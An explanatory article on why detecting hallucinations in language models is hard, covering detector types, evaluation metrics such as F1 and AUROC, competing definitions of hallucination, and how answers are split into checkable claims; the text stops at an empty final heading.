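# Why Detecting Hallucinations in Language Models Is Hard: Factuality Checking, Ground Truth and Evaluation

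## How hallucination detectors work and how they are scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. A hallucination usually means an answer, or part of one, that reads well but is false or has no support in the material the model was supposed to use, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. A hallucination detector is a procedure that takes an answer, or a single statement from it, and either flags it as hallucinated or scores how suspect it is.

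Detecting hallucinations requires a separate procedure because of how developers build language models. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, this text consists of fluent language with no statements labeled true or false, and the model has to approximate its overall distribution. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday may still produce a plausible date. Later training removes some of these errors, and a model with a search tool can look things up, but no step in generating text checks the finished sentence against the facts.

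For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT replied that Kalai had completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is right, but the year should be 2001 and the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The other two chatbots placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007. Because ChatGPT's invented title is close in subject to the real one, a reader who checked only the university might trust the rest of the answer. ChatGPT's sentence contains one true claim and two false ones, where a claim is a single statement that a checker can judge by itself.

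### Four kinds of detector

Detectors differ mainly in what they compare a model's answer with. This is called the reference, and it may be a known correct answer, a document, a database or a set of web pages. Some detectors use no reference.

Checking an answer against a supplied document suits systems that answer from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input, so a detector can check the answer against the same passages. One method uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) splits the answer into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each, and estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. The hallucination score of the whole answer is one minus the average of these probabilities. If three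 claims receive 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. The drawback of averaging is that one invented claim among nineteen supported ones hardly changes the score. The detector in *Fast and Faithful* (2026) takes the document, question and answer as one long input and marks each token of the answer, rather than each claim, as supported or hallucinated. Both methods test faithfulness, meaning that everything in the answer has support in the reference. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness because a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages. If a passage is wrong, a faithful answer repeats the error and passes the check.

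When no document comes with the question, the natural choice is to check the answer against evidence found by searching. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), most checkers of this kind break a long answer into verifiable units, retrieve evidence for each unit and combine the verdicts. SAFE, a checker from 2024, uses a language model to split the answer into individual facts, searches the web for each fact and judges from the results whether it has support. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted about 107 searches per answer when they ran SAFE. Their own system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or thing, skips the search where the model's confidence is high and reuses evidence across claims, which reduces the count to about three. Both systems still missed many unsupported claims. On one of the study's two test sets, SAFE marked 64% of them as supported and EAVer marked 42%.

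Detectors that use signals from the model itself need no reference. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by their access to the model. With access to the text alone, a detector can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, tests whether fresh samples support or contradict the original answer. With access to the model's token probabilities, a detector can compute how unlikely the words of the answer were, or use a measure called semantic entropy to compute how widely several sampled answers vary in meaning. With access to the activations (the numbers that the network computes on the way to each word), one can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is hallucinated. Sampling is slow, and *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) estimates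 that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating an answer once. Sampling also misses unsupported claims that a model repeats consistently in every sample, as Bouke points out.

An LLM judge is a second language model prompted to grade the first one's answer. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis found judges in 17 of 50 studies from 2023 to 2025, more than any other technique, although their review excluded methods that need a supplied document. In six of the 17, the judge used evidence from the web or a knowledge base, so the method overlaps with search-based checking, where a judge can perform the last step. The other eleven relied on what the models had learned in training. A judge can also hallucinate, and it may approve a false claim or reject a true one if it lacks the relevant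 knowledge or shares the biases of the model it is grading.

### Flagging an answer, measuring a model, testing a detector

People use "hallucination detection" to mean three different tasks, and can easily quote a result from one as if it applied to another.

In a running system, a detector checks individual answers, and each verdict matters because it can determine whether a user receives an answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) added two checks to an assistant that answers from a long-term memory. Before the model answers, the first check estimates whether the retrieved memories are sufficient for the question. After the model answers, the second tests whether the answer follows from those memories. When a check fails, the system can try again or decline to answer. With an LLM judge performing both checks, accuracy on the answers given rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but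 the system declined to answer 35.9% of the questions.

To measure a model's error rate, evaluators ask it a fixed set of questions and count the wrong answers. OpenAI reports such counts for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The two models have similar accuracy but very different error rates. An error count can be correct even if some of the individual verdicts are wrong. A grader that misses ten hallucinations and wrongly flags ten correct answers still gets the right total, but it would be poor at catching hallucinations in a running system.

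Testing a detector requires answers already labelled as hallucinated or not. The test measures how well the detector's output matches those labels. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets in this way, using the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and then dropping the abstentions. The results measure the detectors' performance, not how often any model hallucinates. Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that most existing benchmarks do not try to measure that frequency. The experimenter may even choose the share of hallucinations in a test set. Bouke, for example, drew 300 hallucinated and 300 clean answers from a larger collection, so the 50% hallucination rate is a result of the sampling.

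### Precision, recall, F1, AUROC and kappa

Suppose that a detector processes 100 answers, 20 of them hallucinated according to the labels, with this outcome:

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" here means "hallucinated", as in a medical test that looks for a disease. The 10 acceptable answers that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 5 hallucinations that it let through are false negatives. It gave the right verdict on 85 answers out of 100, which sounds good until one notices that a detector which never flags anything would score 80. Hence the preference for measures that concentrate on the hallucinations:

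- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 100 answers would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.60, but the F1 is 0.33.

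F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, and papers differ on this. If "acceptable" is the positive class, the same table yields an F1 of 0.90. Zheng and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each class, which here is 0.78. Three papers could therefore correctly report 0.67, 0.78 and 0.90 for the same detector. Zheng and colleagues also report a "false support rate", the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes as supported. This is one minus the recall on unsupported claims, so EAVer's rate of 42% corresponds to a recall of 58%.

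Most detectors give each answer a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an answer is flagged as a hallucination. Parchiev and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on their training data, while Rathmayr and colleagues fix it at 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly drawn hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly drawn sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags one answer of each kind and its F1 is 0.50. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches both hallucinations and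 raises F1 to 0.80, but does not change the AUROC. Unlike precision and F1, AUROC also stays the same when hallucinations become rarer.

AUROC and F1 can rank detectors differently. Rathmayr and colleagues tested several detectors on the same 2,700 answers. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large, a trained detector that marks unsupported words. At a cut-off of 0.5 the order reverses, with an F1 of 0.763 for the probe and 0.792 for LettuceDetect. No other cut-off would have raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.006, so the reversal must come from what the measures count. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of answers, including pairs far from any sensible cut-off, while F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off each answer falls. A more extreme case in the same experiment was a small language model prompted as a judge. Its AUROC was a mediocre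 0.661 and its F1 only 0.239, apparently because it almost never answered "Yes" when asked whether anything in the response lacked support.

Researchers use kappa at an earlier stage, when they check the labels themselves. It measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the table above showed two people's verdicts, with the first person's in the rows and the second's in the columns. They would agree on 85 of the 100 answers. But the first calls 25% of the answers hallucinated and the second 20%, so if they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would still be expected to agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A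 high kappa shows that the labellers applied the same standard, which is a good sign but doesn't prove that the labels are true, since two people can make the same mistake.

### The decisions behind a score

All of these numbers depend on labels. To produce the labels, evaluators have to define what counts as a hallucination, decide whether to judge whole answers or separate claims, choose a reference to check against and who or what assigns the labels, and assemble the test set.

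The AUROC of 0.894, like any such figure, depends on how hallucinations are defined and labelled and on which answers are tested. Rathmayr and colleagues do not divide answers into claims. They count a whole answer as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported by the retrieved passages that came with the question. The labels come from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers by six language models in which people marked the unsupported words. The test set is a portion of that collection, and 34.9% of the answers in the test set are hallucinated.

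Li and colleagues also used RAGTruth, but they had four other models write new answers and GPT-4o-mini label them. They tested, among other methods, the semantic entropy probe, which uses the model's activations for a single answer to estimate how much sampled answers would differ in meaning. In an earlier evaluation cited by Rathmayr and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.809 on RAGTruth. In the test by Li and colleagues, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.74, depending on which model had written the answers.

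## What counts as a hallucination

### From unsupported to untrue

The word "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where it at first had a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to programs that sharpen a blurred picture, or fill a gap in one, by adding plausible detail. Machine translation researchers then used the word for a fault in which the program produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the one it was supposed to translate.

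Work on summarisation gave "hallucination" a stricter meaning. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if it contained any run of words that the source document did not support, although they allowed paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the document. For 500 BBC articles, three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries by four computer systems and by the journalists who wrote the articles. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' sentences had served as introductions to the articles and often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. "President Obama" could count as a hallucination if the article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without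 stating that he held it.

"Unsupported" therefore did not mean "false", though in the systems' summaries it was a good sign of falsehood. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check the systems' hallucinated summaries and found that over 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

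Two terms from this period, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, remain standard. In the wording of Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. For example, a summary contains an intrinsic hallucination if it gives 2021 as the year American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine when the article gives 2019. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines never mentions China, a summary stating that China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not the claim is true.

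Maynez and colleagues had distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations somewhat differently, by where the material came from. One system, summarising an article on the 2016 London election, described the candidate Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. They classed this error as intrinsic because the system had recombined names and offices from the article. Under the later definition it is extrinsic, because the article did not say whether Khan had ever been mayor. Counts of the two types from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

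Chatbots often answer without a source document, and question-answering researchers came to treat general knowledge of the world as the source. That led people to call any false statement a hallucination. The older sense is still in use. The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of image descriptions, counts "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even if the beach is in Thailand.

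*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses yet another reference, the model's training data. A claim is a hallucination if those data do not support it. The choice of reference can change whether an output counts as a hallucination. When a model recites a real person's telephone number that it memorised in training, Ji and colleagues count the number as a hallucination because it was not in the input, but it is not a hallucination when the training data are the reference.

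*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts how often researchers use each sense of "hallucination". It covers 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these papers, 40% used the word for any factual error, 35% for a confident factual error, 21% for output unfaithful to a given source, which is the older sense, and 4% for output that contradicts itself.

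### Two criteria and the case that divides them

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two main senses as formal criteria. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the reference and *c* a claim in the answer. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts the claim. Then:

- *a* fails **faithfulness** if it contains some claim *c* for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
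- *a* fails **factual correctness** if it contains some claim *c* for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is specific enough to verify and is untrue.

Deciding what counts as a hallucination depends on distinguishing a reference that fails to support a claim from one that contradicts it. Suppose a dataset gives only "Paris" as the reference answer to "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | Case | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
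|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Correct, nothing added | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Correct, with a false addition | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Lyon" | Wrong | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Paris, on the Seine" | Correct, with a true addition | Hallucinated | Acceptable |

The two criteria disagree only when an answer adds true information that is not in the reference. A one-word reference supports almost nothing, so the faithfulness criterion counts practically any more informative answer as a hallucination. That strictness may be just what the user wants when the task is to summarise a full document, as Valjakka and colleagues accept. They object to benchmarks that set out to measure truth but label answers by whether the reference supports them. In their experiment, LLM judges given a faithfulness prompt erred mostly by flagging answers that people had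 accepted as factually correct.

The second criterion applies to whole answers, so an answer that is correct on the main point still fails if it includes a false detail, such as the date 1887. Vague answers can pass. "A large European city" would be a useless reply to the question about France, but it contains no specific falsehood and so is not a hallucination. Annotators judge whether a claim is untrue by starting from the reference answer, and they consult outside sources only where the reference leaves the claim open. If the reference is wrong, a true answer that contradicts it fails. The criterion therefore comes close to factual correctness in the ordinary sense only if the reference answers are correct.

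### Reference worlds

Both criteria require a reference and leave open which one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build that choice into the definition. Before anyone calls an output hallucinated, they argue, three things need specifying:

- The **reference world** is whatever settles the truth, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. Formally it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations can occur.
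- The **view function** picks out the part of this world that the model can see.
- The **conflict policy** ranks sources that disagree, for instance by letting retrieved documents override what the model remembers.

A truth function then marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

In their opening example, a model reads a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. If the reference world is the passage, and the policy is that nothing outside the passage may override it, then the reply is a hallucination because it contradicts the address given there. The reply is true if the reference world is the actual one and the policy is that facts about it override the passage.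 The view function is the same in both cases, since the model has read the same passage.

A model that answered "221B Baker Street" would receive the opposite verdicts, and the second seems harsh, because hardly anyone who asks where Holmes lives is asking about actual London residents. Adding the world of the stories as a third reference world would fix this. The definition doesn't specify which of the three to use, but an evaluator has to choose one to apply it.

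Programs that act can also hallucinate. Suppose an agent has to press "Submit" on a web form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it tries to click a "Submit" button, it has hallucinated, because its action implies that the page has such a button. If it reads the page correctly but presses "Cancel" because it planned badly, it has made a different kind of error.

Liu and colleagues present the earlier definitions as special cases of their own, which is not quite right as it stands. Their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, and most extrinsic hallucinations are merely unknown. In one of their examples, a retrieved document says that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, is fictional and has no capital. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. Under their definition the claim about the capital is false and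 the one about the population is unknown, whereas the faithfulness criterion counts both as hallucinations. An evaluator can get the same result within their framework, but only by explicitly adding a rule that whatever the source omits is false.

A second difficulty is that the paper's formal test doesn't match its description of hallucination. The paper describes hallucination as a fault in the model's internal picture of the world, and it sets aside cases where a model may represent its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound sure. The test covers only the claims in the output, so a false claim fails in either case.

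The clearest gain is in settings where a computer program creates the reference world and can therefore label every answer. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,718 questions about simple grid worlds, chess positions and Linux terminal sessions. In some grid levels, a notice-board contradicts what the agent has seen, and the conflict policy is to trust the agent's own observations. GPT-5.5 did best of the models tested in the grid worlds, with 5.0% of its answers false. Its rate was 0.4% on questions about what was directly visible, but 25.3% on questions about cause and effect, such as those involving fire, floods or pressure plates. Many researchers would call the cause-and-effect errors failures of reasoning, not hallucinations. The terminal labels are less independent than the rest, because another language model, GPT-5.4, generated those questions from records of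 changes to the file system.

### Confident error and the re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues favor a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a confident incorrect response. "Confident" here merely means that the response expresses no uncertainty. They argue that fluency no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other responses, because modern models are almost always fluent, and that an error stated without reservation gives readers no cue to check it.

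They then divide these errors by asking the question again. The experimenter rewords it without adding hints, varies the instructions and changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Each question receives one label for a given model:

- If the answer to the original wording is correct, there is no hallucination.
- If it is not correct but at least one variant produces the correct answer, the error is a **semantic illusion**.
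- If no variant produces the correct answer and at least one response expresses uncertainty, the label is **expressed uncertainty**, which is not a hallucination.
- If every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a **confabulation**.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a language model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it, in which case rewording the question may be enough to correct the answer. A confabulation suggests that the knowledge is missing or out of reach, and that the model needs an outside source or more training.

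Kim and colleagues wrote 30 rewordings of each question, with the help of AI tools, to see how many the test needs. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of roughly 0.8, though some agreement is expected because the ten come from the same 30. For routine use, they recommend using ten rewordings, keeping randomness in the model's choice of words low or at zero, and checking that the labels are stable on one's own data. They also advise treating the confabulation rate as an upper limit, because another rewording can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not back.

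The labels also depend on whether any instruction invites the model to admit ignorance. When all the instructions asked for an answer only, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After the researchers added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A confident error in reply to the original question can therefore stop counting as a hallucination because the model admitted ignorance when prompted differently.

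One correct answer among many attempts is also weak evidence that a model knows the answer. For the median question with a semantic illusion, one of the two main models answered correctly on only 17% of rewordings and the other on 13%. Some of these correct answers may reflect unreliable recall, and others may be lucky guesses, especially where a question has few plausible answers. The test cannot distinguish between the two.

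Distinguishing error from admitted uncertainty has support among researchers, at least in principle. In a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations. Respondents answered before they saw the proposed taxonomy, which is a strength of the survey. However, the sample was small, and "uncertainty" covered both uncertainty expressed in a model's output and uncertainty that a detector estimates from that output. A researcher could agree that "I don't know" is not a hallucination and still use estimated uncertainty to look for hallucinations.

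### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Papers use the word "hallucination" differently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The wrong answer is their standard example of a confabulation. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer. Conversely, Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from its training data.

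| What happens when the question is repeated | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The two usages conflict on their typical cases, but they are not exact opposites, as the middle row shows. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The older usage is still current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, also describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent from one sample to the next.

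### Four awkward answers

Suppose that in 2017 a model names Boris Johnson as mayor of London, although he left office in 2016. If the reference is a news article from 2015, the answer is faithful to it. If the reference is an answer recorded in 2015, the model's answer also passes the factual-correctness test, and the true answer, "Sadiq Khan", fails. Liu and colleagues deal with this by attaching a version to the reference world, such as a Wikipedia snapshot from a stated date. They concede that the test then measures consistency with that snapshot rather than truth. For Kim and colleagues, the verdict also depends on how recent the correct answer on file is. If that answer is current and the model names Johnson however the question is worded, they class the error as a confabulation. It is not a confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues use the term, because the model is consistent.

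Hedged errors cause more disagreement, as when a model asked for the capital of France replies "I'm not sure, but perhaps Lyon". Under the faithfulness criterion, the verdict depends on whether the evaluator extracts the claim "the capital is Lyon" or keeps the "perhaps". Valjakka and colleagues accept a plain "I am not sure", but their factual-correctness prompt has LLM judges check for conflict with the reference before they check for uncertainty, so the mention of Lyon would probably count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues exclude such hedges from their definition unless the model makes a testable claim, such as a probability of 70%. Kim and colleagues class the reply as expressed uncertainty, provided that no rewording of the question gets the model to answer "Paris".

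Suppose a model that has never learned a person's birthday guesses a date and happens to be right. If the reference contains the date, none of the definitions counts the guess as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues do not test it further because the first answer was correct, and Farquhar and colleagues require a confabulation to be wrong. The guess counts as a hallucination only against a different reference, either a document that the model was supposed to answer from and that does not mention the birthday, or training data that does not include the date. A detector that flags the guess has found an answer the model had no basis for, but a test based on most of these definitions would count the flag as a false positive.

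An abstention seems the easiest of the four to classify, since "I don't know" makes no claim about the question and so contains nothing unsupported or false. Only the taxonomy of Kim and colleagues counts some abstentions as hallucinations, which is surprising because it takes the most care to separate uncertainty from error. If a model declines to answer a question and then answers a rewording correctly, their rules label the case a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the model may never have said anything false. This seems to happen because they label questions rather than single responses. The rule conflicts with their own principle that a hallucination is a confident error, and anyone who adopts the protocol would do well to exclude such cases.

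### Why keep more than one definition

The best argument for a single definition is that results are otherwise hard to compare. Liu and colleagues ask what it means for a technique to reduce hallucinations by 40%, and whether the improvement would carry over to another task. Readers can't answer either question without knowing what the researchers counted as a hallucination. A model might summarize more faithfully but answer questions from memory less accurately.

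But the definitions serve different purposes, and no single one would serve them all. A doctor who wants a summary of a patient's record needs to know that everything in it comes from the record, so even a true addition is unwelcome. Someone who asks a chatbot a history question has no document in mind and wants a true answer. A developer deciding whether to reword prompts or add a search tool needs something like the re-elicitation test, which Kim and colleagues have so far tried only on short factual questions with known answers. Using only their definition would also exclude the one-fifth of papers in their audit that use "hallucination" to mean unfaithfulness to a source.

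It is more reasonable to keep several definitions and require researchers to state which one they used for each published score, including the reference and how they treated true additions and hedges. The choice of definition can change a result by several points with no change in the model. Maynez and colleagues found that the best of the four systems that summarised the BBC articles had a hallucination rate of 73% when every unsupported addition counted, and 65% when they excused the summaries that their annotators found to be true.

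## Dividing an answer into claims that can be checked

A one-word answer such as "Paris" is right or wrong, but a biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong career, so a single verdict does not describe it well. Even single sentences can have this problem. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. If an evaluator fails any text that contains an error, a biography with one wrong date scores no better than one that is entirely invented. Adding a "partly supported" label helps little, because annotators disagree about when to use it.

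Most checkers of long answers therefore divide the text first, a procedure called decompose-then-verify. Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. She later won two Nobel Prizes, a remarkable achievement." A checker takes the following steps, though the order varies:

1. Split the text into claims, here one about the move and one about the prizes.
2. Restore missing context, which researchers call decontextualisation. "She" becomes "Marie Curie".
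3. Discard whatever evidence cannot settle, such as "a remarkable achievement".
4. Compare each remaining claim with a fixed source or with the results of a search for that claim.
5. Combine the verdicts. The result may be the share of claims that have support, or a stricter verdict that fails the whole text if any claim lacks it.

### FActScore and its successors

The standard version of this procedure is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an answer *y* and a reference *C*, the score is

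f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered, so abstentions do not count. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the formula and all three assumptions.

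Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy these assumptions. They asked three systems about 183 people and had annotators check every claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The annotators also marked some claims as irrelevant to the person, and judging from the published figures, these stayed in the denominator. PerplexityAI produced more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones, and excluding the irrelevant ones would raise its score to about 85%.

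Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Later systems have changed individual steps. SAFE, for example, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, while VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reference never contradicts itself. The system estimates how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim, then computes the probability that the claim is true given all the passages. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, so the claim has a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59.

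The FactReasoner evaluation used 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels and gave every checker the same claims and passages. With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83 and FActScore 0.73. FActScore's average estimate of the share of supported claims was 0.59, close to the human figure of 0.62, but its estimates for single biographies were off by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.11 for FactReasoner. Most of the improvement came from comparing each claim with the passages retrieved for all the other claims, and modelling conflicts between passages added almost nothing. Those comparisons take a lot of computation, since a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim can require almost 2,900 of them, while FActScore needs 31.

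### Which statements a checker should keep

A checkable claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", in which the numbers are checkable but "iconic" is an opinion. The claim that a critic called the flag iconic would be checkable, because a checker can establish whether the critic said so.

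Predictions are similar. No evidence available today can settle whether it will rain in New York tomorrow, but a checker can look up whether rain is forecast and, by the day after tomorrow, check the prediction itself. Vague statements can be true or false, but checking them achieves little, because almost any flag has "numerous" stars or stripes by someone's standard. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) therefore assumes that the more precise a quantity is, the more it deserves checking.

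Some sentences fit more than one of these classes. The list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, tries to resolve such ambiguities from the question and the surrounding text, and discards the whole sentence if it cannot. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI honesty, suggests scoring each plausible reading and weighting the scores. Discarding the sentence is simpler, but any error in it goes unchecked.

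Extractors differ greatly in which sentences they take claims from. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim. SAFE's extractor produced claims from more than 93% of the sentences that contained none. VeriScore almost never did this, but it extracted nothing from 32% of the sentences that did contain a claim. Claimify extracted nothing from 6% of the sentences with a claim and wrongly extracted claims from 12% of those without one. However, Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and they used only one collection of answers.

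### The size of a claim changes the score

Suppose a model writes three sentences about an invented chemist, Mara Lindqvist, and only the last is false.

| Coarse claims | Fine claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist born in Uppsala in 1931. | She was Swedish. She was a chemist. She was born in Uppsala. She was born in 1931. | True |
| She taught chemistry at Lund University from 1960 to 1985. | She taught chemistry. She taught at Lund University. She began in 1960. She stopped in 1985. | True |
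| She won a Nobel Prize. | She won a Nobel Prize. | False |

The score is 2/3, or 0.67, with three coarse claims and 8/9, or 0.89, with nine fine ones, although the text and the error are the same. Finer splitting can also lower the score. If the last sentence said that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1970 with two colleagues, a splitter could turn that one fabrication into three or four false claims.

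Splitting has no fixed stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) gave people and seven language models detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents. Agreement still varied widely, especially on how finely to divide conditions and lists, although the comparison between two people covered only three documents. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims for both.

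One way to reduce the problem is to give partial credit within a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a core of subject, relation and object, plus any qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has a core (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. Each part counts as one unit, so if the verifier finds only the year wrong, the sentence scores 2/3. VeriScore would treat the sentence as a single claim and give it 0. Partial credit makes sense if the core can be true without the qualifier, but a population figure with the wrong year may be the wrong figure.

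On the same 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 on average and VeriScore's by about 0.09, with small variations across five underlying models. When the researchers scored each of TriQua's claims as a whole, without partial credit, the average difference rose to between 0.09 and 0.10. The human scores came from finely divided facts, which favours a method that also counts small units.

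### Lost context and lost hedges

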